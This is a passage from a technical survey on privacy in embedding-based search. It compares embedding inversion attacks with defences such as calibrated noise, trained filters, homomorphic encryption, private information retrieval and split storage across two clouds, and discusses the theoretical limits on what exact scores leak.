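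Simply retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings works poorly. The corrector compares the target with the embedding of its latest guess, and both now carry independent noise. The noise in their difference has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 in a single embedding. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks, and most of what the corrector measures is noise.

DAEI therefore cleans the embeddings before inverting them. Normally one would train a denoiser by comparing its output with the exact embedding, which this attacker doesn't have. Wang and colleagues use a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, to get around this. For a noisy embedding y with d numbers and a denoiser h, they minimise

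|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

The first term keeps the output close to the input. The second penalises a denoiser that copies the noise, because div h(y) measures how strongly each output number reacts to the corresponding input number. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have a first term of zero and a div of d, for a total of dσ², which is the average squared error of the noisy embedding. On average, the formula equals the true squared error for any denoiser, even though it doesn't use the exact embedding.

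Wang and colleagues trained the denoiser first, then trained an inverter on its output. They continued training the two together so that the denoiser learned to preserve the information the inverter needed. Finally, they trained a corrector that compares a denoised target with denoised guesses. They used up to seven million texts and tested the attack on passages cut to 32 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 for two open encoders.

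| Training and target | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, token F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact embeddings, no noise on the target | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Trained on exact embeddings, noisy target | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Trained on noisy embeddings, noisy target | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| Denoiser and inverter trained separately | 36.2 | 72.1 | 26.9 | 58.5 |
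| DAEI, trained together | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

Against GTR-base, DAEI reached more than three-quarters of the BLEU score that vec2text reached without noise. On medical exam questions, which were outside its training data, it scored 48.7, compared with 17.4 for the model retrained on noisy embeddings. It scored only 7.9 on news articles, but the attack on exact embeddings also scored only 10.2. Doubling the noise to 0.02 without retraining lowered DAEI's score on texts like its training data only to 39.7.

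The denoiser removes only 29% of the squared error for GTR-base and 24% for GTE-base. It also can't add information about the text, since its input is just the noisy embedding. That embedding already contained the information, but earlier attacks failed to use it.

Wang and colleagues did not report how many passages were recovered exactly, or test noise above 0.02. Their setting is harder for the attacker than a typical theft, because someone who steals a noisy store built with a public encoder can compute exact embeddings of any text, add noise to them and train a denoiser on the pairs.

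### Differential privacy

Tuning noise until a known attack fails gives no assurance about the next attack. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets the amount of noise by a mathematical guarantee instead. In its local version, the data owner adds the noise before anything leaves their hands. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

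Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

When ε is small, someone who sees the output can therefore learn little about which text produced it. With ε = 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one text as under another, but the factor rises to about 22,000 with ε = 10. Normally distributed noise satisfies a slightly weaker version, which adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side.

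The guarantee is demanding because it has to hold for the two most different texts. Embeddings of length 1 can be up to 2 apart. For that distance, the formula that Razeghi and Rahimi (2026), in *ScoreShield*, use to calibrate normal noise gives

σ = 2√(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 9.9. The noise on a 768-number embedding would be about 270 times as long as the embedding. It would shift each similarity by about 10, while similarities without noise lie between −1 and 1.

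Kurilenko ran this kind of calibrated test in the SHARD paper. At ε = 1, nDCG@10 was at most 0.011, so search had effectively stopped working. Search matched its normal quality only at ε = 32,768, where an attacker could link at least 99.5% of records to their other copies.

The noise that stopped vec2text is in the same range. For normal noise, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averages D²/(2σ²), where D is the distance between the two embeddings. With σ = 0.01, this is 20,000 for D = 2 and still 2,000 for two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Light noise therefore gives no meaningful guarantee under this definition.

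Most work on embeddings uses a weaker definition, metric differential privacy, which lets the protection fade with distance:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two embeddings, so ε is a rate per unit of distance. At ε = 10, the factor for two embeddings 0.1 apart is 2.7, which hides small differences in wording. Two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart, and the factor is about 1.4 million, so the guarantee does little to hide what the text is about. Search needs the subject to stay recognizable so that it can find relevant texts, but the subject can include private information such as a patient's diagnosis.

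### Noise aimed at sensitive words

The standard way to satisfy the metric definition is to add Laplace noise evenly in all directions. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, argue that this wastes noise on dimensions that hold no sensitive information. In their method, SPARSE, the user lists the words to protect, such as names or diseases. The system copies sentences containing those words, removes the words from the copies, and trains a classifier to tell the originals from the copies using as few dimensions of the embedding as possible. It then adds most of the noise to those dimensions.

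Tsai and colleagues measure leakage as the share of sensitive words that appear in the attacker's reconstruction. The table compares SPARSE with plain Laplace noise at ε = 10, with vec2text as the attack. Usefulness is nDCG@10 times 100, except for STS12, where it is the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity.

| Collection | Leakage (%): no defence | Leakage (%): plain noise | Leakage (%): SPARSE | Usefulness: no defence | Usefulness: plain noise | Usefulness: SPARSE |
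|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 60.1 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 74.3 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| FiQA | 77.4 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| Quora | 89.3 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 |
| NFCorpus | 88.2 | 29.7 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 27.3 | 29.6 |

SPARSE did better on both measures in all four rows, and by a wide margin on the short questions from Quora. Another published mechanism, which changes only the direction of the embedding, performed about the same as plain noise. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, SPARSE still lost almost a third of the search quality while leaking almost a third of the sensitive words. Raising ε to 20 restored search quality to 32.7 but increased leakage to 53%. SPARSE also did worse in some cases, leaking more than plain noise at every ε from 20 upwards on STS14, another set of sentence pairs.

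Tsai and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence by fine-tuning vec2text and GEIA on its output and training a word predictor like Song and Raghunathan's in the same way. Fine-tuning doesn't give vec2text a denoiser, though, so the fine-tuned attack is closer to the third row of the DAEI table than to the last. The word predictor was the simplest attack and the hardest to stop. On STS12 at ε = 10 with SPARSE applied, it recovered 29.6% of the sensitive words, while vec2text recovered 19.3%.

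In clinical notes, SPARSE cut the leakage of words giving the patient's sex from 88% to 28%. This doesn't mean that the embeddings hide it, because the measure counts only words in a reconstruction, and a probe choosing between two sexes would be right half the time by guessing.

The protection covers the words the user lists and, to a lesser extent, related words. Protecting single weekday names reduced leakage of those words by 76%, of similar words by 46% and of unrelated words by 12%. Sensitive content that the user forgets to list therefore gets little protection.

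The formal guarantee is weaker than ε = 10 suggests, because it measures distance in a way that stretches the dimensions marked harmless. Where the classifier gives a dimension no weight, the noise is at least a thousand times weaker than on the sensitive ones, and the exponent for texts that differ only there is a thousand times larger. The scale of the noise is also unclear. As published, the sampling procedure for 768 numbers produces plain noise with an average length of 768/ε, or 77 at ε = 10. That would overwhelm an embedding of length 1, yet the table shows a moderate loss of quality. Either the embeddings were much longer than 1 or the experiment scaled the noise down, and either would weaken the real guarantee.

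*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a neural network to generate the noise. The network proposes a random change to the embedding and a direction to avoid. The system removes the part of the change that lies along that direction and scales the rest to a fixed length. During training, the network gets a higher reward if the changed embedding stays close to the original, if a classifier detects no personal information in it, and if it lies near the centre of a cluster of other embeddings. The cluster idea comes from a defence for face embeddings.

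On four text classification tasks, TextCrafter kept vec2text's BLEU score below 3, with classification accuracy between 74.5% and 79%. Normal noise with σ = 0.1 protected the text about as well but lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73%. Accuracy without any protection was 86% to 98.5%, so even TextCrafter's learned noise reduced it considerably.

Tang and colleagues criticise plain noise because adaptive attackers can filter it out, but they don't report testing an attack retrained on TextCrafter's output. They also didn't test search. A classifier only needs to keep a few groups apart, while search has to rank thousands of documents, so a loss of ten to twenty points in classification probably means a much larger loss in ranking. Their theorem proves that the change to the embedding has a fixed length, has no component along a chosen direction and receives at least a certain reward, but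 it doesn't limit what an attacker can recover. In the algorithm, they describe that direction as the sensitive one, which would mean that the embedding's position along it stays the same.

### Noise on the scores

An operator can also leave the embeddings unchanged and add noise to the similarity scores the system returns. In ScoreShield, Razeghi and Rahimi assume a trusted operator who holds the exact embeddings. The system compares a query with every stored record, adds normal noise to each score and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping depends only on the noisy score, so it does not reduce privacy.

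The guarantee protects single records, so someone who sees all the noisy scores and knows every other record in the database still learns little about the remaining one. It holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so testing it doesn't require retraining an attack. It addresses two real dangers. Attackers can query a chatbot's search system to find out whether a particular document is in its database, and they can use a biometric system's exact match scores to improve a fake step by step.

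The guarantee does not protect against theft of the store, which contains the original embeddings. It also requires the same noise as in the formula above, because replacing one record can change its score by up to 2. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 9.9, and clipping would set about 92% of the scores to exactly −1 or 1. A usable ranking requires a far larger ε.

Each release of scores also covers only one query, and the privacy losses of further queries add up. Adding noise of the same strength to the embeddings themselves would shift each score just as much, but a single release would cover every later query. ScoreShield can also release a table of the similarities between all pairs of records. The correction step helps more with this table, making the total squared error for n records grow with n² instead of n³. The table is useful for finding duplicates or clusters but doesn't answer new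 searches.

### Trained filters

A trained filter is a neural network that converts each embedding into a protected one. It is meant to remove the wording and keep what the application needs. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, a 2024 preprint by Liu, Yao and colleagues, introduced the best-known example, Eguard. Its filter has 24 transformer layers, the building blocks of language models. The filter is trained to reduce the mutual information between the text and the protected embedding, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It is trained at the same time to maintain performance on a chosen task, such as finding the stored question most similar to a new one.

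The mutual information between a text and its embedding can't be computed directly, so a second network estimates it. The preprint's stated aim is to reduce this quantity, but its equations maximise it. The AAAI conference version, *Eguard* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes minimising it. It also trains the filter to keep texts apart when their keywords have opposite meanings.

The results look much better than those for noise. For embeddings from the T5 encoder on the question task, an attack recovered tokens with an F1 of 98.2 out of 100 from unprotected embeddings and 3.6 from protected ones. The share of correctly matched questions fell only from 96.9% to 96.7%. With a method based on differential privacy, the attack's F1 was 23.5 and only 50.2% of the questions were matched correctly. Over 95% of tokens were protected, according to both versions of the paper. The few recovered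 words were mostly ones like "the" and "is".

The attack on unprotected embeddings scored 98.2 partly because the researchers trained it on the same data they tested it on. This makes the drop look larger, but it also makes the attack on protected embeddings stronger than a typical one.

The researchers did retrain the attacker against Eguard. In one test, the attacker used the filter to produce protected embeddings for all the datasets and trained a new decoder on them. The decoder reached an F1 of about 6. In another test, the attacker trained a network to turn protected embeddings back into the originals and recovered less than 8% of the tokens.

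Both attacks run once, without checking the output. An attacker who has the filter could embed a guess, pass it through the filter and compare the result with the stolen record, which is the feedback that makes vec2text so accurate. The preprint doesn't test this or a search through a reference corpus, although its own usefulness results suggest that the search would work. If protected embeddings lead to the most similar question 97% of the time, an attacker who can make protected embeddings of candidate texts should usually find the right candidate the same way. Eguard has no secret key to prevent this, so its protection against lookup depends on keeping the filter secret.

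Eguard's protection and accuracy both fell noticeably when the researchers applied a filter trained on one encoder to another encoder's embeddings. An operator would have to train a new filter after each change of encoder, and for each task. Only one of the four tasks the researchers tested, finding similar questions, was a search task. The results on that task are weak evidence of how well Eguard would match short questions to long passages, which most encoders already struggle to do.

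STEER protects the query but leaves the stored documents as exposed as before. The user's computer embeds the query with a local model, so the company that runs the database never receives the words. It still receives an embedding, which has to be close to those of the relevant documents. Attacks that work across encoders, such as ALGEN and vec2vec, are therefore an obvious test of STEER.

### What counts as an adaptive test

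A test is adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and has adjusted the attack to it. The DAEI experiment shows that retraining alone may not be enough. Retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings gave a BLEU score of 19.2, well below the 62.5 for exact embeddings, and a researcher who stopped there might have called the noise effective. An attack with a different design reached 48.8 on the same noisy embeddings. Even when a retrained attack fails, its score is therefore only a lower limit on the leak, because a better attack may recover more.

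The defences in this section have faced very different tests:

| Defence | Attacker retrained on the protected embeddings? | Usefulness measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, σ = 0.01 | Not in 2023 or 2025; yes in DAEI, which recovered much of the text | Search |
| 8-bit rounding | No | Search |
| SPARSE | Yes, by fine-tuning three existing attacks | Search and sentence similarity |
| TextCrafter | None reported | Classification |
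| ScoreShield | Not needed, since the guarantee covers any attacker who sees only the scores | Accuracy of the released scores |
| Eguard | Yes, with a new decoder and an inverse network, but without feedback | Four tasks, one of them a search for similar questions |

Trained defences have a longer record in face recognition, where some designers built the protection into the encoder during training, leaving no separate filter for an attacker to undo. Later attacks still re-identified many of the people. The closest equivalent for text is Song and Raghunathan's encoder, which reduced inversion by only 30%.

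The face attacks also suggest a test that has rarely been applied to text defences. An attacker can identify a person in a face database by matching the stored face with a photo from elsewhere, even without a good picture of it. The equivalent for text is to look up a protected embedding in a reference corpus. Tsai, Tang, Liu and their colleagues all measured how many words an attack could recover, but none ran this lookup. Kurilenko's linking test is the closest to one, and noise failed it at every strength that kept search quality normal.

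## Search over encrypted embeddings

The rotations, noise and filters in the previous sections leave the server with vectors it can compare by itself, so a thief who steals them can make the same comparisons. With encryption, the server computes similarities on numbers it can't read, and the key holder can still recover everything exactly.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer, which only the key holder can read. In one common type, the secret key s is a list of numbers. To encrypt a whole number m, the client picks a random list a and a small random error e, and sends a together with

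b = a · s + Δm + e

Here Δ is a large fixed number, and all arithmetic wraps around at a still larger one. The key holder subtracts a · s from b and rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ, which removes the error. To anyone else, b looks random. The security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of finding a hidden linear function from slightly wrong results. Cryptographers believe that this is infeasible, but nobody has proved it, as Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*.

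Multiplying a and b by a whole number d gives an encryption of dm, and adding two encryptions gives an encryption of the sum. A similarity score is a sum of products, so a server that can read the documents can score an encrypted query with these two operations. In the doctor's search for "trouble breathing at night", multiplying the embeddings by 5 turns the query into (3, 4) and the note on waking up short of breath into (4, 3). The server receives encryptions of 3 and 4, multiplies them by 4 and 3, and adds the results to get an encryption of 24. The doctor's computer decrypts this and divides by 25 to get the original similarity of 0.96.

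The errors grow with the embedding values. If the total error exceeds half of Δ, decryption gives the wrong answer, so designers round embeddings to small whole numbers. With 768 numbers rounded to 8 bits each, a score has about 24.8 million possible values. With 3 bits it has fewer than 14,000, which leaves more room for errors and reduces the computing resources encryption needs.

### Fetching a record without naming it

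Even if the scores are encrypted, the client still has to request the best document. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch a record without revealing which one. With a single server, the client sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the wanted record and a 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies each record by its entry and adds up the results. The sum is the wanted record, still encrypted, because the zeros cancel all the others.

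A second version uses two servers that hold identical copies and don't share what they see. To fetch note 3 of four, the client picks a random set of notes, say 1 and 4. It asks server A to combine notes 1 and 4, and server B to combine notes 1, 3 and 4, where combining means flipping each bit of one note where the other has a 1. Combining the two answers cancels notes 1 and 4 and leaves note 3. Each server sees only a random set, but if the servers compare requests, they can tell that the client wanted note 3.

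### One query from start to finish

In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers*, Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues (2026) use both techniques in a system for doctors who consult a commercial medical reference. The provider won't share its collection, and the doctor doesn't want the provider to know what a patient may have.

The doctor's computer embeds the question, rounds the embedding and encrypts it. The provider's server multiplies it by every document embedding and returns one encrypted score per document. For the four notes in the example, the computer decrypts the scores 24, 20, 15 and −15 and picks the first note, which has the highest score. It then sends the encrypted list (1, 0, 0, 0), and the server returns the text of that note, still encrypted. The server does the same work whatever the question, so the data it processes reveals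 neither the question nor the chosen note.

Tremblay Thibault and colleagues also protect against a server that cheats. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of its collection in advance, and each answer comes with a proof that the server used that collection. The user's computer checks the proof before decrypting the answer. Without this check, a server could send a manipulated answer and learn about the question from what the computer does next.

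Rounding to 3 bits loses little search quality if the scale is well chosen. In many encoders, one coordinate is far larger than the rest, and scaling to fit it rounds the others too coarsely. One encoder scaled this way kept only 77% and 73% of its nDCG@10 on two biomedical collections. Clipping the large values raised this to 97% and 99%. On 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, three of five encoders kept at least 98.4% of their recall@5, and the weakest kept 92%.

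The main drawback is speed. A query over a collection the size of a clinical reference takes one to three minutes of server time, and a query over the medical literature it draws on takes hours. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues suggest using the system when people expect to wait, such as when preparing for a meeting about a cancer patient.

### Public collections

The provider in that system still stores its own documents and embeddings unencrypted, so a thief who breaks in can read both. Tiptoe, a 2023 system for private web search, also leaves its collection unencrypted because it assumes the collection is public. It groups the documents into clusters, and the client uses a published list of cluster centres to choose the cluster nearest to its query. The client then sends an encrypted list with one block per cluster, containing the query in the chosen cluster's block and zeros in the others.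 The server multiplies the whole collection by this encrypted list, so it can't tell which cluster the client chose.

Kermarrec and colleagues ran Tiptoe and three other schemes on the same machine and data. On 100,000 passages, a Tiptoe query took about 190 times as long as an ordinary one. Their ranking puts Tiptoe's privacy highest of the four because it hides which cluster a query targets, but that is privacy for the query. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, list Tiptoe among the systems that don't try to keep the collection confidential, and say that searching a single cluster noticeably lowers its search quality.

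Newer systems for public collections are faster. PACMANN walks through a graph of similar documents and fetches each step by PIR. It always takes the same number of steps to hide the path, which comes to 20 round trips per query on MS MARCO. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the walk. Its client uses a small, fixed number of PIR requests to find documents that share keywords with the query, then fetches their embeddings by PIR and ranks them itself. The fastest version answers in 0.098 seconds, compared with 0.293 for the fastest PACMANN setting. Both systems need a preparation phase that passes data from the collection to the client, which rules them out for confidential documents. Hua and colleagues report that each PACMANN client downloads 59.6 GB for a collection of 100 million vectors.

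### Encrypting only a shortlist

*Pointing the Way* describes a compromise for a provider that sells access to its documents. The user's computer sends a rough description of the query, which the provider uses to choose a shortlist. Only the scoring of the shortlist uses homomorphic encryption, so the encryption overhead doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

The rough description is a 256-bit code, computed by a specially trained version of the encoder. The user's computer randomises the code before sending it, so that similar queries are hard to tell apart. The provider shortlists the documents whose codes differ from the randomised code in the fewest bits. It scores them against the encrypted exact query, and the user's computer decrypts the scores and picks the best few. Meanwhile, the provider sends the user all the shortlisted documents in encrypted form. A technique called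 oblivious transfer then gives the user the keys to only the chosen documents, without revealing the choice to the provider.

For the question "Who made the poppies at Tower of London?", the closest codes belonged to passages about 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage with the answer ranked 1,439th, but encrypted scoring moved it to fifth, within the ten documents the user opens.

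With 2,000 candidates and randomisation on, the system kept 99.4% of the nDCG@10 of a full search, averaged over three collections and two encoders. In a chatbot answering questions over 2.68 million passages, it added 0.375 seconds to an answer that took 5.75 seconds. The provider's machine ran 128 threads, so this figure doesn't apply to modest hardware.

Hua and colleagues also used the ZSInvert and GEIA attacks to test how much text an attacker could recover from the codes. They adapted ZSInvert to the defence by having it compare the codes of its guesses with the stolen code.

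| Measure | Original embedding | Binary code | Randomised binary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSInvert: reconstructions close in meaning to the original | 92% | 59% | 25% |
| GEIA: token F1 | 54.5 | 36.8 | 23.7 |
| Predicting the topic of a news article (F1) | 88.7 | 87.7 | 85.3 |
| Predicting the author among 50 (F1) | 38.8 | 22.4 | 17.4 |

Shortening an embedding to bits therefore removes some information about the wording, and randomising removes more, but the topic remains almost intact, as search requires. The ZSInvert test used documents, but the provider in this system receives codes of queries. Queries are usually shorter, and other studies have found short texts easier to recover.

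The formal guarantee, a form of differential privacy, adds little at this setting. It allows a given code to be up to e⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10²⁷) times as likely under one query as under another that differs in a single bit. As with the noise defences, the evidence for privacy is that the tested attacks failed.

### Splitting the store between two clouds

To protect a collection from the company that hosts it, the owner has to hide the stored embeddings too. Kermarrec and colleagues tested two schemes that do this with a single server, EMVP and BNTM. The client encrypts the document and query embeddings, and the server multiplies them without reading either. EMVP was about four times slower than ordinary search and answered 12 queries per second over 8.8 million passages, with a recall@10 of 0.9. BNTM was about 22 times slower, but it lets the client check the server's answer and relies on an older,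 better-studied hardness assumption. In both schemes, the server still sees which clusters each query searches.

*SPRUCE* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) instead splits every bit of the stored embeddings into two shares, held by different cloud providers. One provider gets a random bit r, and the other gets r combined with the true bit. Each share alone is random, so a thief has to break into both clouds to learn anything from the embeddings.

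The clouds can compute on shares by exchanging masked messages, but multiplying this way is slow and uses a lot of traffic. Scoring a million documents with 8-bit embeddings would take 9.4 minutes and 88 GB per query. Spruce therefore starts with 128-bit codes, which the clouds can compare mostly without exchanging messages. This takes 0.48 seconds and 86 MB. The codes alone rank documents poorly, with an nDCG@10 of 0.27 on one collection where full embeddings reach 0.54, so Spruce uses them only to select candidates. Each cloud then sends its shares of the candidates' full embeddings to the client, which combines the shares, ranks the candidates and fetches the best documents by two-server PIR.

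An optional version, called private pruning, first fetches about a fifth of the collection by PIR and searches only that part. The table compares the systems, but the researchers used different collections and hardware, so small differences in speed don't show which system is faster.

| System | Who can read the stored collection | What the server learns about a query | Search quality compared with ordinary search | Cost per query |
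|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe | The server | Nothing | Lower, since it searches one cluster | 190 times the time of ordinary search |
| Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | The provider | Nothing | 92% to over 98% of recall@5 | 1–3 minutes for a clinical reference |
| *Pointing the Way*, 2,000 candidates | The provider | A randomised code and the shortlist | 99.4% of nDCG@10 | 0.39 seconds, 9.4 MB |
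| Spruce, full search | Neither cloud | Which records are candidates | 95–98% of nDCG@10 | 0.21–2.97 seconds, 36–486 MB |
| Spruce, private pruning | Neither cloud | How many records are candidates | 94–97% of nDCG@10 | 0.06–1.09 seconds, 10–117 MB |

Spruce's times are for a very fast link of 10 gigabits per second between the clouds. At 100 megabits, a full search of the largest collection, 5.4 million documents, took 40 seconds instead of 3. The times also exclude the time the clouds need to prepare random data before each query. On a 1-gigabit link, this preparation limited full searches of that collection to 185 per hour.

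The design also depends on the clouds not pooling their shares. If they did, they could reconstruct the original embeddings and run any of the inversion attacks on them, although the documents would remain encrypted under the client's key.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation and encrypts nothing. A language model writes several questions that each document could answer, and the system stores the embeddings of those questions instead of the document's. Inverting an embedding then yields a question rather than the document. Against an attacker who knew the method, the recovered text had an average ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, of 34 out of 100. Search quality stayed close to that of an unprotected system. But word overlap can miss what a question reveals. For example, someone who recovers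 "Which inhaler helps with asthma at night?" from a patient's record has learned the diagnosis. Because there is no key, anyone who steals the store can also search it.

### What the returned records reveal

Encrypted search can hide every embedding but still reveal to the server which records it returns. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on DCPE is discussed above, built an attack called SAGE that uses only this information. It requires record identifiers that stay the same across queries, but the identifiers can be meaningless.

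SAGE links two records if queries return them together. The strength of the link is the number of queries that returned both, divided by the number that returned at least one. Suppose three queries return records {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Records 1 and 2 appear together twice, and all three queries return at least one of them, so the strength is 2/3. Records on the same subject are strongly linked. If the attacker knows the categories of a few records, SAGE spreads those categories along the links to the rest.

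Zhang and colleagues let the attacker watch 2,000 queries that each returned 100 records. The table gives the share of records that SAGE put in the right category.

| Collection | Categories | Always guessing the commonest | SAGE, knowing only how common each category is | SAGE, 1% of labels known | The same, with DCPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
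| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

The 84.3% figure comes from the easiest collection, which has only four categories. Without any labels, SAGE did worse than always guessing the most common category on two of the four collections. It could still group related records, but it couldn't tell which category each group belonged to. With labels, it also correctly inferred the category of 87.4% of queries on AG News and 20.3% on CIFAR-100.

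A simple method can do much of this. On AG News, giving each record the label of its nearest labelled neighbour was right 79.8% of the time. The attacker also doesn't need to observe for long, since SAGE reached 80% with 100 queries. The noise in DCPE made the search miss about a quarter or more of the correct results, but it hardly affected the attack because the wrong results were mostly on the same subject as the right ones.

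Renaming the records once doesn't help, because the new names also stay the same from query to query. Zhang and colleagues simulated a system that renames every record after 50 to 500 queries, so that nobody can connect the old names with the new ones. The attack became much weaker, unless the attacker could recognise the labelled records again after each change. Zhang and colleagues don't present this as a working defence.

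Systems that fetch records by PIR hide the signal completely if the search beforehand hides it too. Tiptoe and the system of Tremblay Thibault and colleagues hide it during the search by processing the whole collection for every query, while PILLAR makes a fixed number of PIR requests. For a confidential collection on one server, Compass hides the path of each search with oblivious RAM, which keeps moving records so that repeated visits look unrelated. According to Hua and Xiao, Compass needs 8 to 9 round trips per query and 3.2 to 6.8 times the server memory of ordinary search.

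A full Spruce search hides which documents the client finally opens, but both clouds see the candidates under identifiers that never change. Hua and Xiao tried to recover each record's ten nearest neighbours from these candidate sets. After 20,000 queries, 10% to 28% of their guesses were right. Doubling each set with random records cut that share by 39% to 57%. They didn't try to infer categories, which SAGE does from similar data. Private pruning prevents the leak from candidate sets because the clouds search a freshly shared copy each time and can't match its rows to stored records. It is faster than the full search but loses a little search quality.

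### Key holders and permitted searchers

Encryption meets the biometric criteria better than the keyed transforms do, as long as the key stays secret. If an owner encrypts the same embeddings again with EMVP, the new copy looks random next to the old one. A thief with both copies therefore can't match their records, whereas with SHARD they could.

Anyone with the secret key can decrypt everything, so who holds it matters as much as which encryption scheme is used. In *GoldenRetriever* (2026), a retrieval server searches documents on behalf of a chatbot without learning the user's question or which documents match. The server that runs the language model holds the secret key. This protects the user from the company that hosts the documents, but not from the company that runs the chatbot.

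People with permission to search are harder to guard against, because the system has to give them answers. *Pointing the Way* gives the user the exact scores of the whole shortlist with every query. Each score is one linear equation in the numbers that make up a document's embedding, so a user who collects enough scores for the same document can solve for the embedding. Hua and colleagues therefore limit how many times an account may score any one document, keeping the limit below the count of numbers in the embedding. They acknowledge that each additional account brings a new allowance, and that a user can eventually collect the whole library a few documents at a time. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues don't try to protect the collection from its users.

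Face recognition with homomorphic encryption has the same problem, since anyone who can submit faces still learns whether they match. In text search, a permitted user can also read the matching documents, so a thief who takes over an employee's account can search for "asthma" and read the notes without inverting any embeddings.

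## Which trade-offs are provably unavoidable

With encrypted search, a server can rank documents without reading them, so no theorem can rule out private search in general. Boldyreva and Tang (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Approximate k-Nearest-Neighbors Search that Hides Access, Query and Volume Patterns*, even hide which records each search touches. The provable limits are on protection against anyone who sees the scores, results or outcomes of comparisons, whether that is the server, a thief or a permitted user. Two of these limits are already known from biometrics. A fuzzy extractor's helper data reduces the entropy left in the secret, and a store that lets an attacker test guesses is no safer than its false accept rate allows.

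### What exact scores give away

If a server can compute the exact inner product of any two stored vectors, including each vector with itself, it can reconstruct the whole set up to a rotation or mirror image. The server can place the first vector along one axis, since its inner product with itself gives its length. The second vector's inner product with the first determines how much of it lies along that axis, and its own length determines how much is left over, which can go along a second axis. The server can place each later vector the same way, using its inner products with itself and the earlier vectors. The rotation or mirror image remains unknown because the server chose the directions of the axes arbitrarily.

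A defence that exactly preserves all similarities between documents is equivalent to a secret rotation, however complicated its construction. It therefore has the same weaknesses as a rotation. For example, clusters of similar documents remain visible, and an attacker can recover the rotation from known pairs of original and protected embeddings.

A server that can score queries against documents but can't compare documents with each other has slightly less information. The scores determine the vectors only up to an invertible linear map, because a matching map on the queries can cancel any such map on the documents. But the same map applies to the whole collection, so an attacker can solve for it with about as many known documents as an embedding has dimensions.

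Someone who knows the queries can solve for a hidden embedding from its exact scores without finding the map, like the users that *Pointing the Way* guards against. In the two-number example, suppose a hidden note scores 0.80 against the query (1, 0) and 0.96 against the query (0.6, 0.8). The note's first number is then 0.80, and its second number, y, must satisfy 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.8y = 0.96, so y = 0.6, which identifies it as the note on waking up short of breath.

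Yao, Li and Xiao, in *Secure Nearest Neighbor Revisited*, used such equations to break the original version of ASPE, a scheme by Wong and colleagues. Wong and colleagues split each vector into two parts according to a secret string of bits, then multiplied the parts by two secret matrices. They argued that an attacker with known pairs would have to guess the string before solving for the matrices, and that there are far too many possible strings to try. Yao and colleagues solve for a document without finding the matrices. The server must be able to compute scores to search, so d known queries are enough. The same attack works on any scheme that yields exact scores, whatever its key. The queries must be linearly independent. If they span only r dimensions, the scores reveal only the part of the embedding within those dimensions.

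Adding fresh noise to every score only slows the attacker down. With m scores for queries in random directions and noise of standard deviation σ on each, a least-squares fit recovers the embedding with an error of about

σd/√m

An attacker who sees 10,000 scores, each with fresh noise of σ = 0.01, can estimate a 384-dimensional embedding of length 1 with an error of about 0.04. With ten times as much noise, the attacker would need a hundred times as many scores to get the same error. Noise that the operator adds once to the stored vector, as in DCPE, doesn't average out, because every score contains the same disturbance. The attacker then recovers the noisy vector.

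Dinur and Nissim proved the best-known result on unavoidable trade-offs in 2003. In their setting, each of n records holds one secret bit, and a system reports the approximate sum of the bits in any chosen set of records. If every answer is off by much less than √n, an attacker can efficiently reconstruct nearly all the bits. The theorem doesn't apply directly to embeddings, which aren't lists of bits, but it shows that small errors in the answers don't protect the data when the attacker can ask many questions.

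### Comparisons and nearest neighbours

A system that returns only comparisons instead of scores can still leak an embedding. Yao and colleagues examined a scheme by Hu and colleagues in which the client holds the encrypted documents and the server holds the decryption key. To guide the search, the server tells the client whether each number in the query is above or below an encrypted value. A dishonest client can choose queries that halve the remaining range with every answer, so it can recover a number stored with 16 bits of precision in 16 answers and an embedding of 384 numbers in 6,144.

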